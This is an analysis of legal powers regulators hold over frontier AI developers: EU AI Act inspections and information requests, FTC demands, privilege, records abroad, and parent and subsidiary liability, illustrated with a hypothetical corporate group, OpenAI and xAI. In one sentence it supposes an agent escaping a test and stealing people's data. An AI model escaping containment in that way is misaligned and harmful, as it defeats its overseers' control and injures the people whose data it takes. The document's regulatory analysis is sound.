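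The new Article 75a lets the Office seek information by simple request or by formal decision. A company may ignore a simple request, but if it replies, the Office can fine it for a false or misleading answer. A company that ignores a decision risks a daily penalty. The wording is clumsy, but the most natural reading caps this penalty at 5% of the company's average daily turnover. If the example group's worldwide turnover in 2027 was €730 million, or €2 million a day, the maximum penalty would be €100,000 a day.

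The Office can also order a company to keep data and documents. This helps a regulator interested in internal use, because a company may routinely delete old access logs and records of what its agents did. An order sent in the week after an incident could preserve evidence that officials would not know how to ask for until months later.

The inspection powers build on *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the EU's general law on checking products, which allows unannounced visits. Before an inspection, the AI Office informs the national authority. The Office must tell the company the subject and purpose of the investigation, but not necessarily in advance. Officials may then enter the premises, read and copy records in any format, and ask staff to explain them. They can record the answers and seal rooms or documents while the inspection lasts. If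 the company obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary.

Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*, a report on the negotiations between EU governments, likens the inspection powers in the second compromise draft to those in competition law. That draft let the Office choose whether to open an investigation when it has reasonable suspicions, whereas an earlier draft had required it to open one. The final text keeps that discretion and also lets the Office use its powers before opening an investigation.

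| Power | General-purpose models, Articles 91 to 93 | AI systems under the AI Office, Article 75a |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Yes | Yes, by simple request or decision |
| Technical access | API, source code, weights, hosting infrastructure | Access to the system, with explanations |
| Question staff on the spot | No express power | Yes, during an inspection |
| Order a company to keep data | No express power | Yes |
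| Enter premises and seal records | No express power | Yes, in the EU |

### Whether officials can enter premises to check a model

Officials can enter premises to check a chatbot but not to check the model inside it. This looks odd, but the wording supports it. Article 75a applies to the Office's tasks under Article 75(1), which concern systems. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention premises, and neither do the European Commission's implementing rules, although those rules describe technical access in detail.

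The Commission's best counter-argument would be that those rules refer to the infrastructure that hosts a model, so an evaluator who needs that infrastructure must be able to go to the data centre. But the rules only fill in the details of Article 92, which mentions "technical means and tools", and a remote login with an administrator's permissions would usually be enough. A court would probably want a clear legal basis before it let officials into a private building, and when the legislature rewrote the enforcement rules in July 2026, it provided that basis only for systems.

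A document request depends on officials knowing what to ask for and on the company finding it and handing it over. In an inspection, officials can look for themselves. For some questions about a model, technical access is more useful than entry to the building. Officials who can run the weights can test what the model does without relying on the company's safety assessment, but they cannot learn from the weights who used the model in June or whether a manager ignored a warning.

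### Reaching the model through the chatbot

From October 2028, the example group sells a chatbot built on its own model, so the AI Office can inspect the Irish subsidiary's office in connection with that product. The documents officials may read there depend on the purpose of the inspection.

Officials checking whether a chatbot labels its output as AI-generated would need the labelling software and perhaps some internal emails, and would find it hard to justify asking for the log of the training run. But they would need training records to check compliance with some other product rules. The July 2026 amendments, for example, prohibit putting on the market a system that foreseeably produces sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if it lacks reasonable safeguards. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, those safeguards could include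 cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse.

Officials inspecting a chatbot can therefore reach a central function, but only for a narrow purpose. They could ask which images the group removed from its data and how it taught the model to decline a request. They would have no obvious reason to read an assessment of whether the model could automate AI research.

The Commission's lawyers could make only a weak argument for a wider search. Officials may examine any material "relevant to the execution of their tasks", and the AI Office's tasks include supervising models. But the paragraph on inspections begins by referring to the tasks assigned "under this Section", and the rules on supervising models are in a different section of the Act.

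Article 75a restricts the use of what officials collect to "the purpose of this Regulation", meaning the whole AI Act. If an official checking refusal training came across an email showing that the group had concealed a serious incident, this restriction would not prevent the Commission from using the email against the group as a model provider. The recitals are stricter about information passing between the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and require the company's agreement.

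The inspection powers are partly modelled on competition law, so its cases offer some guidance. In *Dow Benelux* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission may use documents from an inspection only for the purpose it stated, but may open a new inquiry into something it found by chance. In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), the Court annulled two later inspection decisions because the Commission had told its inspectors before the first search about a suspicion outside that search's scope. If the AI Office sent people to Dublin to check image safeguards and privately asked them to look out for an unreleased model, it could lose the case that followed.

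Officials have wider access to a developer that sells a high-risk product, such as a hiring tool. *Article 74* entitles the authorities to the data sets used to develop a high-risk system, and to its source code if they cannot assess the system without it. A national authority investigating another company's high-risk system can also obtain information about the model it is built on. The Act, as reproduced by SpringLex (2024), gives the AI Office 30 days to supply the information it considers relevant. So the example group might have to answer questions about how it trained its model because a customer in Spain had built a hiring tool on it.

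### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office made its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining the power to demand it. Mondaq dates them to 29 August 2026, but that was a Saturday, so they may have gone out a little earlier.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the Office. These companies were asked for the summaries and an account of how they comply with copyright law. The other set concerned safety and security, including independent evaluations and the protection of models against physical, human and AI-related threats. The Commission named no recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The Swiss financial site cash.ch gives the same figure for both subjects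 together. If Mondaq's more specific account is right, the number of companies that received safety questions is not public.

The safety questions were partly about central functions, since a developer protects its weights for the whole company rather than for one product. According to Mondaq, the monitoring questions were about models already on the market. Questions about the July incidents followed only in November.

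In December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. More than three months of correspondence is not unusual for an inquiry of this kind. The implementing rules let the Commission demand information before it opens proceedings. After sending a developer its preliminary findings, it must allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. It generally has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, and each new request restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

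Full enforcement starts later for older models. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives the date as August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025.

### Investigations that need no product approval

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't need a rule about AI models to investigate a developer. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. When the FTC suspects one, it can issue a civil investigative demand, a written order to produce documents, answer questions or testify under oath. It can also order companies to file reports about their business for a general study, even if it suspects none of them. It can use both powers on companies that have never applied for a licence or submitted a product for testing.

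The FTC therefore depends less on a model's release than the AI Office does. Suppose the example group told customers in July that its unreleased models could not reach the internet, and the FTC had reason to doubt it. The agency could demand the California subsidiary's access logs to check the claim, even before the new model went on sale. A practice can also be unfair without any false statement, if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. A test from which an agent escaped and stole people's data might qualify.

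The FTC has much less basis for action when a company's internal use harms nobody and the company has said nothing about it. The agency looks for wrongs done to consumers, so it has no general mandate to examine whether a developer takes too many risks with its research.

In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation, which the agency could open without waiting for any company to release a model. But the official did not say what the agency suspected, so the confirmation is not evidence that the FTC regards internal use as an unfair practice.

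The FTC's tools are also slower than an inspection, because it does not arrive unannounced and seal records. A company can ask the agency to narrow or withdraw a demand, and if the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. Judges usually support the agency. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), they enforce a demand if it is within the agency's authority, it is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. The FTC's main advantage is that three of the example group's four companies, including the one that trains the models, are in the United States.

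### What a company can refuse to hand over

A company that receives a demand will often argue first that the material is irrelevant. Under Article 91, the Commission must be able to explain why it needs the information to assess compliance. This is easier to explain for the number of chips used in a training run than for their price.

Legal privilege, which protects communications between a client and a lawyer, may protect less in the EU than in the United States. In competition cases, the Court of Justice protects correspondence with independent lawyers qualified in Europe, but in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) it refused to protect correspondence with a company's in-house lawyers. No court has decided whether the same rule applies to inspections under the AI Act. If it does, officials in Dublin could read a memo that the California subsidiary's in-house lawyer wrote about a security failure, although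 American law would normally protect the same memo from the FTC. A developer could ask an outside law firm to investigate its incidents, which might protect the firm's advice but would not make the access logs privileged.

If the courts again follow competition law, staff who answer questions in an inspection also have some protection. The Court of Justice held in *Orkem* (1989) that the Commission may require a company to supply facts and documents but may not force it to admit an infringement.

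Trade secrecy rarely entitles a company to withhold information from officials, but it does give them a reason to keep the information confidential. The Commission may ask a developer to mark its business secrets and explain each one. If the developer does not do so in time, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission opened a case against one developer using confidential evidence from a rival, it could still show the unredacted evidence to the accused developer's outside lawyers and technical experts, who may not pass it on to their client.

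Courts check how the AI Office uses these powers, but mostly afterwards. In countries that require a judge's approval for an inspection, the judge decides whether the planned measures are arbitrary or excessive and may ask what grounds the Office has for its suspicions. In practice, the Office would therefore struggle to inspect without any suspicion in those countries, even though Article 75a allows it to inspect before it opens an investigation. The judge cannot demand the Office's file or question whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can rule on whether the decision behind the inspection is lawful, and a lawsuit there does not normally suspend the decision.

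### Records outside the EU

Article 75a lets officials enter only premises "located in the Union". For the example group, that means the Irish subsidiary's office, which may hold few records of training or internal use.

The restriction applies to the building, but it is less clear that it applies to the data. Officials may examine records in any medium, and Article 75a also mentions remote inspections. If an engineer in Dublin can open the California subsidiary's safety assessments on her laptop, an official inspecting the Dublin office could plausibly ask her to do so. The group could prevent this by cutting off the Irish staff's access. It might also have a good security reason to do so, since attackers would have fewer accounts to steal.

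Technical access to models has no such territorial wording. An evaluator in Brussels can test weights in Texas over a network connection, as long as the developer sets one up. For functions abroad, the powers over models may therefore be more useful than the power to enter premises:

| Record or asset | Location | The AI Office's best tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer contracts | Ireland | Inspection | Little information about training |
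| Training log | California | Document request | Officials cannot search for it themselves |
| Weights of the released model | California | Remote evaluation | The developer must provide the connection |
| Access log for an unreleased model | California | Document request | The Act may not cover the model |
| Chip lease | Texas | Request for clauses on compute or security | The developer may redact the rest |

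Article 54 of the Act also requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a general-purpose model on the market. Free, open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years, answers the AI Office's questions and cooperates with it. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) notes that the authorities may contact the representative as well as, or instead of, the provider.

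A representative gives the AI Office someone to write to, but doesn't ensure that the Office can find out what happened, because the representative could be a small firm with technical documents and no access to the developer's systems. If the developer breaks the rules, the representative has to end the arrangement and tell the Office. The warning is useful, but the Office then loses its contact in Europe. In the example group, the Irish subsidiary could act as representative if the California subsidiary were the provider. If the Irish subsidiary is itself the provider, Article 54 does not apply, because the provider is already in the EU.

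A regulator that cannot enter a company's premises can also use fines. The example group, with a turnover of €730 million, would risk a fine of up to €21.9 million for ignoring a request about its model, or about a twentieth of the cost of the chips for its training run. The EU can collect from a company with bank accounts and customers in Europe, but it would have more difficulty with one that has neither, since American courts traditionally do not enforce foreign penalties.

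Exclusion from the EU market can cost a developer much more than the maximum daily penalty. If the group earned a quarter of its revenue in the EU, losing those sales would cost it about €500,000 a day, five times that penalty. The threat is credible only if the Commission is willing to take a popular product away from European businesses. It is also weaker against a developer that earns little in Europe, and it has no force if the developer never planned to sell the model there.

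### The talks over Claude Mythos Preview

In May 2026 the Commission wanted to examine two powerful models. OpenAI had voluntarily offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Officials had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos Preview, which only selected companies could use, but still could not say whether they would get access. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, avoided saying whether it had formally asked for access.

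The Decoder concludes that European regulators depend on AI companies to volunteer access. That was clearly true in May 2026, but the case does not show how much leverage the Commission lost because Anthropic withheld Mythos from general sale. The Commission's enforcement powers did not begin until August, so it could not have compelled access in May even if every business in Europe had been using the model. OpenAI offered access while the Commission still lacked those powers. The UK's AI Security Institute had also tested Mythos directly, which suggests that a developer's confidence in the testers can matter as much as their legal powers. When journalists asked how the Commission would keep such access secure, Regnier gave no specifics.

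The Commission would have a better argument in a similar dispute now than before August. Supplying a model to a single European partner in the course of business probably counts as placing it on the market. The Commission could then demand an evaluation under Article 92 and fine a developer that refused. A developer could avoid this by choosing only partners outside the EU.

The Commission would still have some influence over a developer that sold its older models in Europe, because few companies want to quarrel with the authority that supervises their other products. But the Commission's legal powers apply to each model separately. It could lawfully recall an older Claude model for breaking the rules, but not to punish Anthropic for keeping a newer model in California.

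## Parent companies, subsidiaries and affiliates

A regulator's order has to name a company, and that company may not have what the regulator wants. In the example group, the Irish subsidiary has the customers, the California subsidiary has the model weights, the Texas subsidiary has the chips and the Delaware parent has the money. Each is a separate legal person that can own property, sign contracts and owe debts, so under ordinary company law none has to perform another's duties or pay another's fines.

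A corporate group has some influence over which of its companies a safety law binds. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the EU AI Act, a company that markets a model under its own name can be the provider even if others developed it, so a group can help determine which company is the provider by choosing whose name goes on the product. Under California's SB 53, a parent that ordered and paid for a training run might count as having "initiated" it, but the state would probably need internal documents to prove that.

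Laws can reach other companies in a developer's corporate group in four ways: by counting affiliates toward a threshold, by extending the regulator's authority to the group, by imposing duties on affiliates or questioning them directly, and by making the parent pay. A law that uses one of these methods often uses only that one.

### Counting affiliates toward a threshold

Under the definitions that Counsel Stack reproduces, the revenue test in SB 53 includes a developer's affiliates, even those linked to it only through intermediaries. Suppose a California subsidiary develops frontier models but sells nothing and depends on transfers from its parent, while its Irish sister company took in more than $500 million the year before. The sister company's revenue makes the subsidiary a large frontier developer, so it must publish a safety framework, which it would not have to do on its own.

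A subsidiary with a rich parent is not one of the smaller startups lawmakers wanted to spare, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. But Out of Control's *More on SB 53* points out that SB 53 counts revenue from the whole company, not just from AI. An oil company with $5 billion in sales would have the full set of duties for its first frontier model, while a specialist AI company with $400 million in sales would not.

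The extra revenue changes only the developer's own duties. The Irish subsidiary does not have to publish anything, and SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation regardless of the group's size. The statute does not define "control", but its definition of an affiliate closely follows American securities rules, which define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through shares, a contract or other means. If a court applied that test, a shareholder with much less than half the shares could count as having control.

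California clearly adds up affiliates' revenue, but it is less clear whether it adds up their compute. If the California subsidiary used 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and the Texas subsidiary then used 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the model's total compute would exceed 10²⁶. A lawyer could still argue that neither company had used enough compute to be a frontier developer. That argument would be harder to make in New York, where the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) defines "person" to include joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert", so the two subsidiaries could count as one developer.

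### Extending the regulator's authority to the group

Until July 2026, the AI Office had authority over an AI system only if the same provider had developed both the system and its underlying model. If the California subsidiary provided the model and the Irish subsidiary provided the chatbot, a strict reading would have left the chatbot to an Irish authority. ai-act-law.eu's *Market surveillance and control of AI systems and mutual assistance* gives the amended Article 75(1), which also covers providers "forming part of the same undertaking". The group can therefore no longer change its supervisor by splitting the model and the chatbot between subsidiaries.

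The rule has four exceptions, for which national authorities remain responsible:

- systems related to products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as toys and medical devices
- high-risk systems for critical infrastructure
- certain systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions
- high-risk systems for the administration of justice

If the example group built a medical device on its own model, a national authority would supervise the device and the AI Office would supervise the model. The Office also supervises AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, regardless of who made the model.

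A company that uses a system falls under Article 75(1) only if it is also the system's provider or belongs to the provider's undertaking. The AI Office would therefore supervise the Irish subsidiary's use of the chatbot, while a Spanish authority would supervise its use by a customer in Madrid. An Irish official who suspects the chatbot breaks the rules can send the Office a reasoned request, but may wait up to four months to hear whether the Office will act.

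None of this creates duties for a parent that is not itself a provider. Article 75(1) determines who enforces "the obligations under this Regulation", and those obligations come from other articles. A Delaware parent that holds shares and sets budgets neither provides nor uses the chatbot. If its staff began using the system, it might acquire a user's duties under the Act, but ownership alone would give it none. Even if the AI Office described the parent as part of the undertaking, it would still need another provision to give the parent an order.

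*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* supports this reading. Recital 31 gives coherence, clarity and effectiveness as the reasons for the change and mentions only providers and the companies within their undertaking that use the systems.

### The competition-law test of an undertaking

Article 75 does not define "undertaking". The European Parliament proposed "group of undertakings", but the final text uses the governments' phrase, "same undertaking". The likely legal test comes from EU competition law, in which an undertaking is an economic unit that may consist of several legal persons. CADE Project paraphrases "same undertaking" as "the same corporate group", which will usually give the same answer as that test.

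The leading case is *Akzo Nobel*, C-97/08 P, which the Court of Justice decided in 2009. The Commission had fined the Dutch chemicals company and four of its subsidiaries €20.99 million for a cartel. Akzo Nobel owned the subsidiaries outright, but it argued that the Commission needed evidence beyond ownership that the parent influenced their commercial policy.

The Court rejected that argument in its judgment (reproduced on BAILII). The Court first asks whether a subsidiary decides independently how to behave on the market or essentially follows its parent's instructions, given the economic, organisational and legal links between them. A parent that owns all the shares can exercise decisive influence over the subsidiary, and the Court presumes that it does. Unless the parent rebuts this presumption with evidence that the subsidiary acts independently, the Commission can fine the parent without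 showing that anyone there took part in the infringement. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the presumption also applies to a parent that holds "almost all" of a subsidiary's capital.

For the example group, the share register would probably be enough to establish a single undertaking. The Delaware parent would have trouble rebutting the presumption because it sets the other companies' budgets.

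The test is less predictable when ownership is divided. In *Dow*, C-179/12 P, the American company Dow and its competitor DuPont each owned half of a rubber manufacturer, according to the case documents on lagen.nu. The Commission could not presume influence from a half share, so it had to prove that Dow had exercised influence. The Court of Justice accepted the Commission's evidence in 2013, but it treated the two parents and their joint venture as one undertaking only for liability for the infringement. If a joint venture trained a model and one of its parents built a chatbot on it, the parent could therefore argue that Article 75(1) does not apply, because that article concerns supervision, not liability.

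### Duties and questions for affiliates

New York's amended RAISE Act requires large developers to disclose their owners. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the disclosure statement must include the developer's trading names, its offices in the state and three contacts. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must also list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of the developer or did so in the past five years. If either is publicly traded, the list covers only owners of 50% or more.

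The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the frontier model is transferred. The transfer requirement is unusual because it depends on who owns the model instead of who owns the company. If the California subsidiary moved its weights to a new affiliate, the state should receive a new statement, even if the same people still owned the whole group.

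The list names owners but not sister companies. New York would learn that the Delaware parent owns the California subsidiary, but the list would not have to mention the Texas subsidiary, which owns no part of the developer. The Department of Financial Services may be able to ask for more, since the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking authority as broad, so the department could plausibly require a chart of the group showing which company holds the chips and the weights.

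The penalty for not filing, or for not correcting false information, is $1,000 a day. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large.

The AI Act's powers to obtain information from affiliates are narrower than those of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Article 91 lets the European Commission question the provider of a model, and the inspection power described in ai-act-law.eu's *Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* covers the premises "of the operator concerned". The term "operator" includes providers, importers, distributors and companies that use a system, but not an affiliate that only stores records. The FTC, by contrast, could send a demand directly to the Texas subsidiary as a company that may have relevant documents.

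### Making the parent pay

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the 3% limit on fines for providers of general-purpose models applies to "their annual total worldwide turnover". Article 99, which covers AI systems, refers to the turnover of an "undertaking". A company's lawyer could argue that the legislator chose different words on purpose, so a fine for a model should depend on the turnover of the legal person that provides it.

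If the California subsidiary is the provider and its only income is €100 million in fees from its sister companies, three per cent of its turnover would be €3 million, so the Act's alternative maximum of €15 million would apply. Three per cent of the group's €730 million turnover would be €21.9 million, which is the maximum the Commission would presumably claim. The gap grows with the size of the group. If the group's turnover were €50 billion, the maximum would be €15 million based on the subsidiary's turnover and €1.5 billion based on the group's.

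The Commission could rely on *ILVA* (2025), in which the Court of Justice held that the maximum fine under the EU's data protection law depends on the turnover of the whole undertaking in the competition-law sense. But that law uses the word "undertaking" in its provision on fines, and a recital expressly refers to the competition rules, so the argument fits Article 99 of the AI Act better than Article 101. Even if the Commission won on the size of the fine, it would have to show that it could collect the money from the parent, because Article 101 mentions only providers.

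The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* specifies in advance when a regulator can hold a provider's related companies liable. The Act regulates online platforms and search services and does not deal with training as such. If a service breaks the rules, the regulator, Ofcom, can address its decision to the provider and its parent together. They are then jointly and severally liable, so Ofcom can demand the whole penalty from either, and both must carry out any corrective steps the decision requires. Ofcom can include a subsidiary or sister company only if its acts or omissions contributed to the failure. An individual who controls the provider can be liable in the same way as a parent.

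A parent can defend itself by showing that it has a majority of the votes but no other form of control, such as the right to appoint most of the board. Ofcom must listen to a company's objections before imposing a penalty.

When companies are jointly liable, the *Online Safety Act 2023* sets the maximum penalty at £18 million or 10% of the group's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. A minister told Parliament that this includes revenue unrelated to the regulated service, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 8th September 2025* (2025).

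| Law | Basis for the maximum fine | Who may have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| EU competition law | Turnover of the undertaking | Subsidiary and parent |
| AI Act, Article 99 (systems) | Turnover of the undertaking | The offender; no express rule for parents |
| AI Act, Article 101 (models) | "Their" turnover, which is open to dispute | The provider |
| UK Online Safety Act, joint liability | Revenue of the group | Provider, parent, controlling individual, affiliates that contributed |
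| California SB 53 | Fixed at $1 million per violation | The large frontier developer |

American law presumes the opposite of *Akzo Nobel*. Constantine Cannon's *A Warning For Corporate Parents In The EU's Akzo Nobel Case* explains that an American parent is presumed to be separate from its subsidiaries and not liable for what they do. Courts make exceptions when a subsidiary is a sham, and a parent remains liable for its own acts. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case, the Supreme Court held that a parent could be liable if it ran the polluting plant itself. By analogy, California might have a case against the Delaware parent if the parent's managers had taken over the training run, but not merely because the parent owned the subsidiary's shares.

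### The example group, company by company

Suppose the California subsidiary provides the model, the Irish subsidiary provides the chatbot, and the parent wholly owns them and the Texas subsidiary. The last column of this table covers the hypothetical case in which a rule like the UK's applies to AI models.

| Company | Revenue under SB 53 | AI Office's authority | Duty to answer the AI Office | Joint liability under a UK-style rule |
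|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware parent | Counts | None through ownership alone | None clearly stated | Yes |
| California subsidiary | Counts; has the duties | As provider of the model | Yes | Yes, as provider |
| Texas subsidiary | Counts | None | None clearly stated | Only if it contributed |
| Irish subsidiary | Counts | As provider of the chatbot | Yes, about the chatbot | Only if it contributed |

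The gap for the Texas subsidiary matters most for security. If a guard there let in an intruder who copied the weights from the data centre, the California subsidiary would be responsible for the poor protection. The Commission would question the California subsidiary, which would have to get the guard's records from its sister company. Under a UK-style rule, the regulator could make the Texas subsidiary pay a penalty and order it to improve the building's security, because its failure contributed to the breach.

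If the parent company had refused to pay for more guards, the AI Act would provide no obvious way to order it to change the budget. A large enough fine on the California subsidiary would probably lead the parent to change it anyway, but only if the parent cared more about keeping the subsidiary in business than about saving the money.

### OpenAI's foundation and its company

Control of OpenAI does not depend on the size of a shareholding. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, that controls a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation can make profits for its shareholders but must also advance a stated mission and consider other people's interests. The two organizations took their present form on 28 October 2025.

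OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* states that the Foundation controls the business. *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public* reports that the Foundation received only 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%. Nolan (2025) also reports Microsoft's share in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*. The Foundation's control comes from its right to appoint the company's directors. Later fundraising has probably reduced both percentages, but that would not by itself remove this right.

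The Foundation is an affiliate of OpenAI under SB 53 because it controls the company. Microsoft is an affiliate only if its shares and contracts give it control, and OpenAI says publicly that control lies elsewhere. Microsoft's status makes little difference to the revenue test, since OpenAI's own sales are far above $500 million. It would matter more if Microsoft held a similar stake in a laboratory with no sales. If that stake did not give Microsoft control, its revenue would not count towards the laboratory's $500 million threshold.

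The EU's presumption of influence would not apply to the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake, but the Commission could use the Foundation's power over the board as evidence of influence. The Foundation would more easily count as a parent under the UK rule, because the right to appoint a majority of directors makes a shareholder a parent whatever the size of its stake. Microsoft would not be a parent, despite its slightly larger stake. If an OpenAI product covered by the Online Safety Act broke the rules, Ofcom could probably hold the Foundation jointly liable.

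New York's statement has the advantage of naming large owners even if they do not control the developer. While OpenAI remains private, its statement should list both the Foundation and Microsoft. After a public share offering, the list could be empty because neither owns half the company. The state could try to keep the fuller list by treating the Foundation as a privately held ultimate parent, but it is doubtful that a nonprofit without shareholders fits that description.

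### xAI within SpaceX

In early 2026, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, SpaceX, merged with XAI Holdings, which owned his AI developer, xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reports that XAI Holdings also owned the social network X and had little revenue compared to SpaceX.

Musk controls the combined company through shares with extra votes. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus for its share offering, says he will be able to elect a majority of the board through one class of shares and the remaining directors through his combined voting power. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* puts that voting power at 85.1%.

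The merger may have changed very little under SB 53. If Musk controlled both SpaceX and XAI Holdings before the merger, they were under common control and SpaceX's revenue already counted toward xAI's threshold. The controlling person can be an individual, so companies can be affiliates without a common holding company.

The merger could matter much more for a European fine. Morningstar reports that the Starlink satellite internet business brought in nearly 70% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, while the AI segment lost $6.4 billion. If a separate subsidiary provides xAI's Grok models, Article 101 might limit the fine to 3% of that subsidiary's turnover. If the whole undertaking counts, the fine would be based on turnover that comes mostly from satellite customers. For a service under the Online Safety Act, the British rule would expressly allow the whole group's turnover to be counted, and Ofcom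 could also try to make Musk personally liable as a controlling individual.

The AI Office's authority is clearer because Grok is also available inside X, which the Commission has designated as a very large online platform. The Office can therefore supervise that use of Grok without deciding whether X and xAI form one undertaking.

New York's statement could reveal less than the prospectus. Once SpaceX's shares trade publicly, the state's list covers only people with an interest of 50% or more. Musk has 85.1% of the votes, but if New York reads "interest" as a share of the company's value, and his share is below 50%, the list need not include him.

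### Investors, joint ventures and licences

A test based on control can miss companies with a great deal of influence. An investor that owns 20% of a developer might supply most of its chips and have a contractual right to run its models, but it would not be an affiliate if someone else appointed the board. A supply contract like the one between SpaceX and Anthropic also does not ordinarily make two companies affiliates, no matter how much one depends on the other.

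A joint venture can avoid the test if its owners divide control equally. Suppose the example group and a software company each own half of a new laboratory and must agree on every important decision, so neither can direct it alone. A court might find that they control it jointly. If it found instead that neither controls it, California would not count either owner's revenue, and a laboratory without sales would escape the duties of a large developer. New York could argue that the owners and the laboratory are a "group of persons acting in concert" and count all their revenue.

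Licences cause difficulties even between clear affiliates. SB 53's transparency report is due when a developer deploys a new model, which the law defines as making it available to a "third party". The law does not specify whether a sister company is a third party. If it is, and the California subsidiary licenses its model to the Irish subsidiary in June for sale in October, the report is due in June. Otherwise, the California subsidiary could claim that it never deployed the model, and the Irish subsidiary could claim that it is not a frontier developer because it trained nothing. A court would probably avoid this result by holding that the California subsidiary makes the model available to customers through its affiliate.

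The same uncertainty affects internal use. The group might let 300 engineers at the Irish subsidiary use the model in July. California's rules on summaries of risk from internal use most naturally cover this if the four companies count as one. If the Irish company is a third party, giving it the model is a deployment, and the engineers' work may not appear in the summaries.

### Whether to treat the group as one

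Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the Court in *Akzo Nobel*, argued that a parent "pulls the strings" and cannot shift responsibility to its subsidiaries, as Mondaq (2009) reported. The argument applies well to AI developers, because the people who buy the chips, approve the training run and decide when to release the model may all answer to the same chief executive. In the same case, the Commission argued that it makes sense for the group to prove that a subsidiary is independent, because the group has all the information about its internal workings.

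Separate companies also have legitimate uses. Investors can put money into a risky project without endangering everything else they own, and lenders to the Texas subsidiary can judge its data centres without predicting whether a chatbot will lead to a fine. Akzo Nobel complained that extending a parent's responsibility too far would punish the parent without fault. That objection has some force when the parent tried to prevent the violation, and more when the company held responsible is a sister company that knew nothing about it.

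Making parents liable can also harm safety. A parent that can avoid liability by proving that its subsidiary is independent has a reason not to supervise the subsidiary's safety work. After *Akzo Nobel*, Constantine Cannon advised companies to explore ways to rebut the presumption of influence. The Delaware parent might follow that advice by leaving every security decision to the California subsidiary, even if the parent's staff were better at making them. A presumption that is very hard to rebut reduces this incentive, because a parent that will probably have to pay anyway gains little by leaving the subsidiary unsupervised.

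The UK's compromise is more convincing than treating every affiliate alike. It holds the parent answerable because the parent can change how the group behaves, and it makes a sister company pay only if that company contributed to the breach. The case against treating the group as a whole is much weaker for requests for information. If a regulator asks the Texas subsidiary how many chips it operates and who uses them, the subsidiary's lenders lose nothing, and the request doesn't require anyone to be at fault. Bank supervisors already collect information across whole groups, and an AI regulator that could do the same would at least know which company to name in its order.

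## Independent audits and how much of a group they cover

A regulator that knows which company to question still needs someone who can interpret the answer. Independent audits can meet this need by having outside specialists examine the developer's work at regular intervals, whether or not anyone suspects a violation. An auditor who visits the example group every year would read the access logs even if no incident had drawn attention to them. The AI Office, by contrast, asked about the July 2026 break-ins only after the companies had disclosed them.

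An auditor normally can't fine a company or order it to change anything, so an audit is useful to a regulator mainly as a source of evidence. The evidence depends on what the auditor checks. An auditor checking the example group's product would test the chatbot. An auditor checking whether the group follows its own safety framework might compare the access log with the framework's rule that only 50 employees may use the new model. An auditor judging whether the framework is adequate would ask whether 50 is too many.

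A group-wide audit would cover every company in a corporate group that performs a relevant function, such as leasing chips or storing weights. None of the American measures adopted in 2026 clearly requires one.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill, SB 315, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), which records those votes, lists no amendments after the Senate's engrossed text, so the audit rules in that text, published by the Illinois General Assembly, presumably became law unchanged.

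The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. If the example group first qualifies when it starts training on 1 March 2028, the duty starts on 30 May, although Illinois has little connection with the group before the October release. The law does not set a deadline for the auditor's report or specify which months the audit must cover, so the group could hire its first auditor in the autumn and receive a report in 2029, a year after the training run.

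The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models, so a large accounting firm that brings in such specialists could qualify.

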